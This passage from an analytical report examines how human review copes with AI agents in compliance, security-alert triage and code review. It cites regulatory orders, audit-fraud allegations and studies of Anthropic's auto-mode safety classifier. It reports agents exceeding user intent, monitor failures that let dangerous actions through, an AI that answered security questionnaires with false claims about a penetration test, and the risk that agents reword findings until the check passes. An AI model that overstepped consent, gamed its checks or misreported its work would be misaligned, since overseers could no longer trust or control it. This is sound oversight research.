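The New York State Department of Financial Services also measured the delays from February 2021 to September 2022. On average, a case investigation started 70 days after the alert, and the report to the authorities came 129 days after the alert. Some reports came more than a year after the alert. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it, so the average investigation began after the recommendation was due.

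If both averages cover the same cases, a case waited 70 days before the investigation began, and the investigation and filing took about 59 more. An agent that halved the time for investigation and filing would have directly cut about 30 days from the total of 129. Any further reduction would have had to come from a shorter queue, which depends on how many more cases the investigators could then finish.

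Block had also set thresholds that limited its alerts. With data from one of its two vendors, the system raised an alert about a Bitcoin transfer only when the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to terrorism-connected wallets, and it blocked the transfer automatically only above 10%. The regulator objected that any transfer to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal, and that Block had no risk analysis to justify a threshold above zero. The order doesn't suggest that Block chose these settings to save work. Still, a company that uses a cost rule to decide what reviewers see should keep a written analysis of each threshold, and should not apply the rule to anything the law forbids outright.

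Reviewing items one at a time can also hide a pattern. One of Block's suspicious activity reports covered 91 people who held 16,811 accounts and had made 19,518 transactions worth $1.6 million. They averaged about 185 accounts each, but each account averaged little more than one transaction and about $95. A reviewer looking at a single account would have seen almost nothing unusual. Grouping accounts by their probable owner would have made the pattern visible and left far fewer cases to review.

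Block has since limited the number of accounts per customer, hired more compliance staff and spent money on clearing backlogs. The order requires an independent monitor to assess whether Block's measures are adequate to prevent new backlogs.

### What the two orders cannot establish

Regulators publish orders about companies that failed. If another company's transactions also grew 25-fold but it hired reviewers in time, no order would describe how it coped. The two cases therefore can't show how often rapid growth leads to a backlog.

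Coinbase and Block both grew quickly, forecast badly and had too few reviewers at the same time. Coinbase also had poor case software, and Block had its new tools. The regulator lists these as causes of the backlogs but doesn't estimate how much each contributed, so it remains uncertain whether more staff alone would have been enough. Neither order gives the number of reviewers before the backlog, the number of alerts arriving each month or the time spent on each alert. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the companies' utilization or test the queueing formulas against their backlogs.

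The cost of a backlog can't be inferred from the size of the fines, because they covered other failings too. Coinbase's penalty also covered a phishing attack that it reported to the regulator months late, and Block's covered faults in its cybersecurity policies and customer disclosures.

The quality check at Coinbase is more informative than the backlog totals because it assessed the reviews themselves. It also complicates Naito's argument that a visible queue is better than an unseen decline in quality, since the visible queue at Coinbase led to pressure to clear it, and quality then declined.

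### The allegations about Delve's audit reports

No comparable order covers vendor-risk reviewers. The closest case is the dispute over Delve, the compliance startup mentioned earlier, but it consists of allegations rather than a regulator's findings. Delve marketed AI agents that would collect evidence and write reports so that customers could get a SOC 2 report in days instead of months.

The detailed accusations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). DeepDelver is a pseudonym for someone who worked for a Delve client. DeepDelver arrived at the figure of 493 near-identical reports out of 494 by searching leaked files for shared sentences, such as one about security software. All 259 Type 2 reports in the files listed the same four controls as impossible to test because nothing had triggered them, and the results were all missing the same word. One of the four controls covered deleting a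 departing customer's data. If each company had even a 5% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about two in a million.

DeepDelver also describes drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its systems. DeepDelver accuses Delve of writing the conclusions and the auditors of signing them without real testing.

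Delve denies this in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik later blamed the accusations on a cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also conceded that Delve had grown fast and fallen short of its own standards. The company removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free new audits and stopped all automation that interacts with audit work. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has dropped Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of the founders described the move as "parting ways".

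Standard controls explain why the reports describe the same safeguards, but not why 259 companies got identical test results. Delve's chief executive offered a better defense when he described the leaked reports as drafts, since the results could have been placeholder text that auditors later replaced. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' own test records would settle whether that happened.

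Even by Delve's account, a draft report exists before the auditors test the controls. If that draft already contains results, the auditor is in the same position as a reviewer who sees an agent's answer before forming a judgment. But the case is weak evidence about AI agents, whichever side is right, because DeepDelver claims that the product contained hardly any AI and relied on prefilled forms, while Kaushik cites more than 600 automated tests.

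An AICPA official warns in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) that some audit firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms instead of their own judgment. The AICPA now advises peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' audits, that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. If a firm completes its audits suspiciously fast, reviewers should compare several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. According to Mondaq, nobody can tell how widespread such practices are, but they are probably not the norm.

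DeepDelver also says that quite a few large customers did not look at the SOC 2 report and only recorded that the supplier had one. Others sent security questionnaires. Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions, partly from policies describing safeguards that DeepDelver's company did not have. One answer claimed a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but the company had only run an automated scan. The company sent the answers anyway and got into difficulty when customers asked for the test report. This account comes from one anonymous person, although that person is also admitting their own company's dishonesty. It suggests that a vendor-risk reviewer with little time would do better to request one or two underlying documents than to read another page of the supplier's answers.

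## Measurements from AI agents at work

At Coinbase and Block, people had to investigate every alert. Where agents now do part of these investigations, a few companies and researchers have measured how much work is left for people and how many errors get through. Many of the figures come from firms that sell agents or advice about them. Nearly all concern banking, computer security or software development, so vendor-risk teams have to judge which ones apply to supplier files.

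### What oversight costs

The share Pan cited comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which attributes 70 to 75% of the customer-service agent's variable costs to human oversight and 20 to 25% to the language model. Halving the cost of oversight would therefore cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the cost of the model would cut them by an eighth at most. The oversight share doesn't measure how many hours oversight takes, and it rises whenever models get cheaper.

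McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs in customer onboarding, which resembles supplier intake. McKinsey, which advises banks on adopting agents, doesn't publish its method for these figures or report how many errors occur in the runs that nobody would review.

The article's other numbers suggest that these reviews are short. An agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and one that onboards 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so each additional customer costs about $2. If three-quarters of that pays for oversight and experts review 10 to 20% of cases, one review costs $7.50 to $15, which is 8 to 15 minutes of an expert's time at $60 an hour. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different examples. Fifteen minutes might be enough to check a customer's identity documents, but it is far too little to review a payroll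 provider's file.

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* claims, citing "our experience", that one person can typically supervise 20 or more agents and that people need to handle less than 15 to 20% of cases. Whether both claims can hold depends on how fast the agents work. If 15% of cases go to a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each, the reviewer can handle three an hour, which is enough for 20 agents only if each finishes one case an hour. If each agent finished a case every ten minutes, the 20 agents would need at least six reviewers. A company should therefore plan its staffing around the number of escalated cases rather than the number of agents.

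### How much triage leaves for people, and what it misses

A low escalation rate can mean that an agent is missing the cases that matter. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this on 1,247 computer-security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. For each alert, an agent searched the logs and then either closed the alert or sent it to an analyst. The attack had caused 225 of the alerts. The researchers compared five common ways of organizing an agent with their own design, AIDA:

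| | Alerts sent to analysts | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Five common designs | 8.5–14.0% | 40.4–70.2% |
| AIDA | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| Perfect triage | 18.0% | 0% |

The last row follows from the number of attack alerts. All five common designs sent analysts fewer alerts than the attack had caused, so they were bound to miss some. A manager who looked only at the analysts' workload would still have preferred any of the five to AIDA.

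Agents missed some attacks because they treated an empty search as a sign of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five agent designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An agent that searches for news of a breach at a supplier and finds none could make the same mistake.

AIDA's own result is less impressive than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the test mostly measured whether agents recognized one conspicuous kind of activity. The other five attack alerts included two in which the attacker was gaining administrator rights.

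Attacks are also much rarer in practice. AIDA escalated about 1% of the harmless alerts. A team that receives 10,000 harmless alerts a day would get more than 100 needless escalations, possibly on a day with no real attacks.

The Singapore bank OCBC has published results from a month of live use. Its system looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A statistical model scores each customer, a language model explains the score in words, and an analyst investigates and decides. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, who all work at the bank, compare it with the fixed rules that OCBC used before. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two:

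| | Fixed rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alarms | about 82 | about 33 |

The three analysts on OCBC's team got 43% more alerts because the bank used the better triage to find twice as many money mules instead of reducing the load. A vendor-risk program that leaves most of its suppliers unassessed might well use better triage to assess more of them, which would keep its reviewers just as busy.

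The number of mules the system misses is harder to establish. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100. OCBC chose the alert threshold with this capacity in mind, and about one in five known mules scored below it. That estimate covers only cases that people had reviewed, so the share missed among all customers could be different. The analysts read the system's explanation before they confirmed a case, so automation bias may have raised the 89% figure.

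The analysts told OCBC that the explanations made triage easier, but Zhang and colleagues at the bank do not report how long the analysts spent on each alert. The explanations also contained mistakes. In a comparison of three language models on 20 alerts, the models sometimes overstated a factor's influence tenfold. The model OCBC chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

Vendor-risk teams also do a narrower task, sanctions screening, in which they compare a supplier's name and address with official lists. Conventional software counts matching letters or words, so it has trouble telling an abbreviated name from the name of a different company. In one example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is the listed Havin Bank Limited, but "Haven Banking Co." is a different company. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested language models on 2,756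 such comparisons. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional method and found 11% more true matches.

Allen and Hatfield work at the Federal Reserve Board and have no product to sell, so their comparison is more credible than a vendor's. But it was a laboratory test in which another language model helped write the near-matches and half of the pairs were true matches, whereas hardly any real suppliers are on a sanctions list. The names belonged to organizations in ten countries, such as France and Canada, so the test provides little evidence about names transliterated from Arabic or Chinese.

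Allen and Hatfield didn't measure the reviewers' time either. If the remaining 8% of false matches are the hardest to settle, the saving in hours will be smaller than 92%. Even so, this result probably applies to supplier work better than the other two results do, because a reviewer can usually settle a doubtful match from registration documents on the same day.

### A second AI model as first reviewer

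A company can also have AI check an agent's output before a person sees it, but the design of the check seems to matter a great deal. In two of the common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent reviewed its own decision with its earlier reasoning still in view. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong.

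AIDA divides the work among several agents. One proposes a decision based on the evidence, and another, working in a separate context, looks for contradictions and missing information. A judge agent then makes the decision, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. Since all the agents ran on the same model, the improvement came from how the researchers organized the work. The test therefore doesn't show how often two different models make the same mistakes.

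The AI company Anthropic uses a similar separation in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, the agent used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, another model checks risky actions in the user's place. That model sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how this worked on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

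| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then a careful look at whatever it flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful check can only release actions that the quick check has flagged. It removes 95% of the needless interruptions but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

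In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The same mistake could happen in vendor-risk work if a manager approved sharing staff email addresses with a supplier and an agent treated that approval as covering salaries.

Under this arrangement, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. Very little reaches the user, who gets involved only if the agent asks, or after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A company that returned weak supplier findings to its agents in this way would save reviewers a lot of reading, but it would have to watch for agents that reword a finding until the check accepts it.

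Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the AI check with people. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the AI check on the same commands. It reports the totals and the two cells in which testers and AI disagreed, from which the other two follow:

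| | AI check blocked the command | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The AI check caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Together they caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the AI check, catching 15% of those it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the same holds for supplier files, a person who sees only the files an AI check has passed will catch a smaller share of errors than tests on ordinary files would suggest.

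The comparison favors the machine for several reasons. Anthropic sells the product, and none of the testers' own code was at risk. A dangerous command also appears in the request itself, unlike evidence that an agent has overlooked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What approval logs reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests, according to Anthropic, which earlier reported 93%. Like the agreement rate in IDC's test, this figure doesn't show whether people really check what they approve. The planted commands are better evidence of that. Testers approved 86% of them, and the share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

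Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections probably happen because users change their minds, not because the plan has errors. But the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. A reviewer might therefore pay more attention when approving the scope of a supplier assessment and its final recommendation than when accepting each of 40 answers. An experiment with planted errors could test this.

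Users who tire of permission requests find ways to stop them. In June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Compliance reviewers may have fewer settings to change, but they can approve findings in bulk. A company should check its logs for bulk approvals before it assumes that reviewers considered each finding separately.

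Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

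The interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching an agent also works better in programming, where a failed test appears within minutes. Someone who watches an agent read a SOC 2 report sees nothing unusual when it skips the auditor's exceptions.

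The same study also supports choosing approvals by type of action. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, so a rule requiring approval for those alone would rarely interrupt people. In vendor-risk work, the rule would cover transferring payroll data but not assigning a vendor the wrong importance tier, an error the company can correct once somebody notices it.

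### Code-review queues

Software teams have the best records of what happens when agents produce more work than people can check. A programmer, or increasingly an agent, submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. The system records who reviewed each change, when they did so, and what comments they left.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief had told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review covered more pull requests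 than human review within months of the order, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

The share of changes that the company later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring evidence that the automated reviewers made up for the reduced human review. In vendor-risk work, a flat rate of corrections after ten months would be much weaker evidence, because faulty software often breaks soon after release, while a weakness at a supplier may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it.

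Individual reviewers also appear to change as they review more of agents' work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

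We would expect longer waits and fewer comments if overloaded reviewers were saving time on each case. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved during 2025, some of the additional approvals were deserved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the rise persisted after allowing for the size of the changes, but it uses the same collection of reviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

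In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of accepted agent-written changes that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written code. This seems to conflict with the preceding finding, but both can be true if more changes get a reviewer and each reviewer does less.

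Whether agents' code gets more review than people's code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' code gets more review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. In vendor-risk assessment, an analyst may start an agent on a supplier file and then approve the result. The team should decide whether that approval counts as independent review before it reports what share of its files people have reviewed.

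AI reviewers haven't clearly shortened these queues:

- In a survey at a large multinational for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up.
- *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) links working with AI reviewers to shorter delays in some groups of projects and longer ones in another.
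- According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers make more suggestions than people, but developers adopt significantly fewer of them. For human reviewers' suggestions, the adoption rate was 56.5%.

These are correlations, and overloaded teams may be the most likely to use AI review. But a simple possible explanation is that somebody has to read every suggestion, including the useless ones. Agents' work can also take longer to check. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A company may therefore underestimate its future review load if it relies on verification times measured on human work.

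### Practitioners' accounts and missing measurements

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said they would review an agent's code if it was limited in scope and came with a reason, evidence of testing and a person accountable for it. Without these, they said they were more likely to postpone or reject it. The answers describe intentions, partly in response to invented scenarios, but they still suggest that a draft for a supplier file should join the review queue only when it has complete evidence and a named owner. The owner would then do some of the checking that otherwise falls to the reviewer.

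Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security staff at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports but rejected them for core decisions such as analyzing an incident. Many felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the models. False alarms had long been the main complaint in such teams, but as the interviewees delegated more, they became more concerned about missing attacks by relying too much on the models. Interviews can't show how often such misses occur, but the common designs made this kind of error in the alert test.

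Published research rarely contains the figures needed to plan a review team. None of the 18 fraud studies that Gabani reviewed showed whether the model's scores were calibrated. Of 14 studies on content moderation, four reported speed, cost or efficiency. Gabani concedes that a more targeted search for moderation studies may explain part of the difference between the two groups, and adds that companies avoid publishing details that criminals could use. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that researchers' tests of these agents are often impossible to compare.

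OCBC's analysts could confirm or clear a suspected mule within the month, but vendor-risk teams get such feedback much more slowly. If agents write 1,000 supplier findings a year, 2% are wrong, and a tenth of the errors come to light within a year, the company will learn of about two errors. If a new model doubles the error rate, the company will learn of about four, but at the old rate it would still learn of four or more by chance in one year out of seven.

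If checkers compared a random 300 of those findings with the original documents and recognized every error, they would find about six errors with the old model and 12 with the new one. That difference is large enough to notice, and the company would have the results within weeks.
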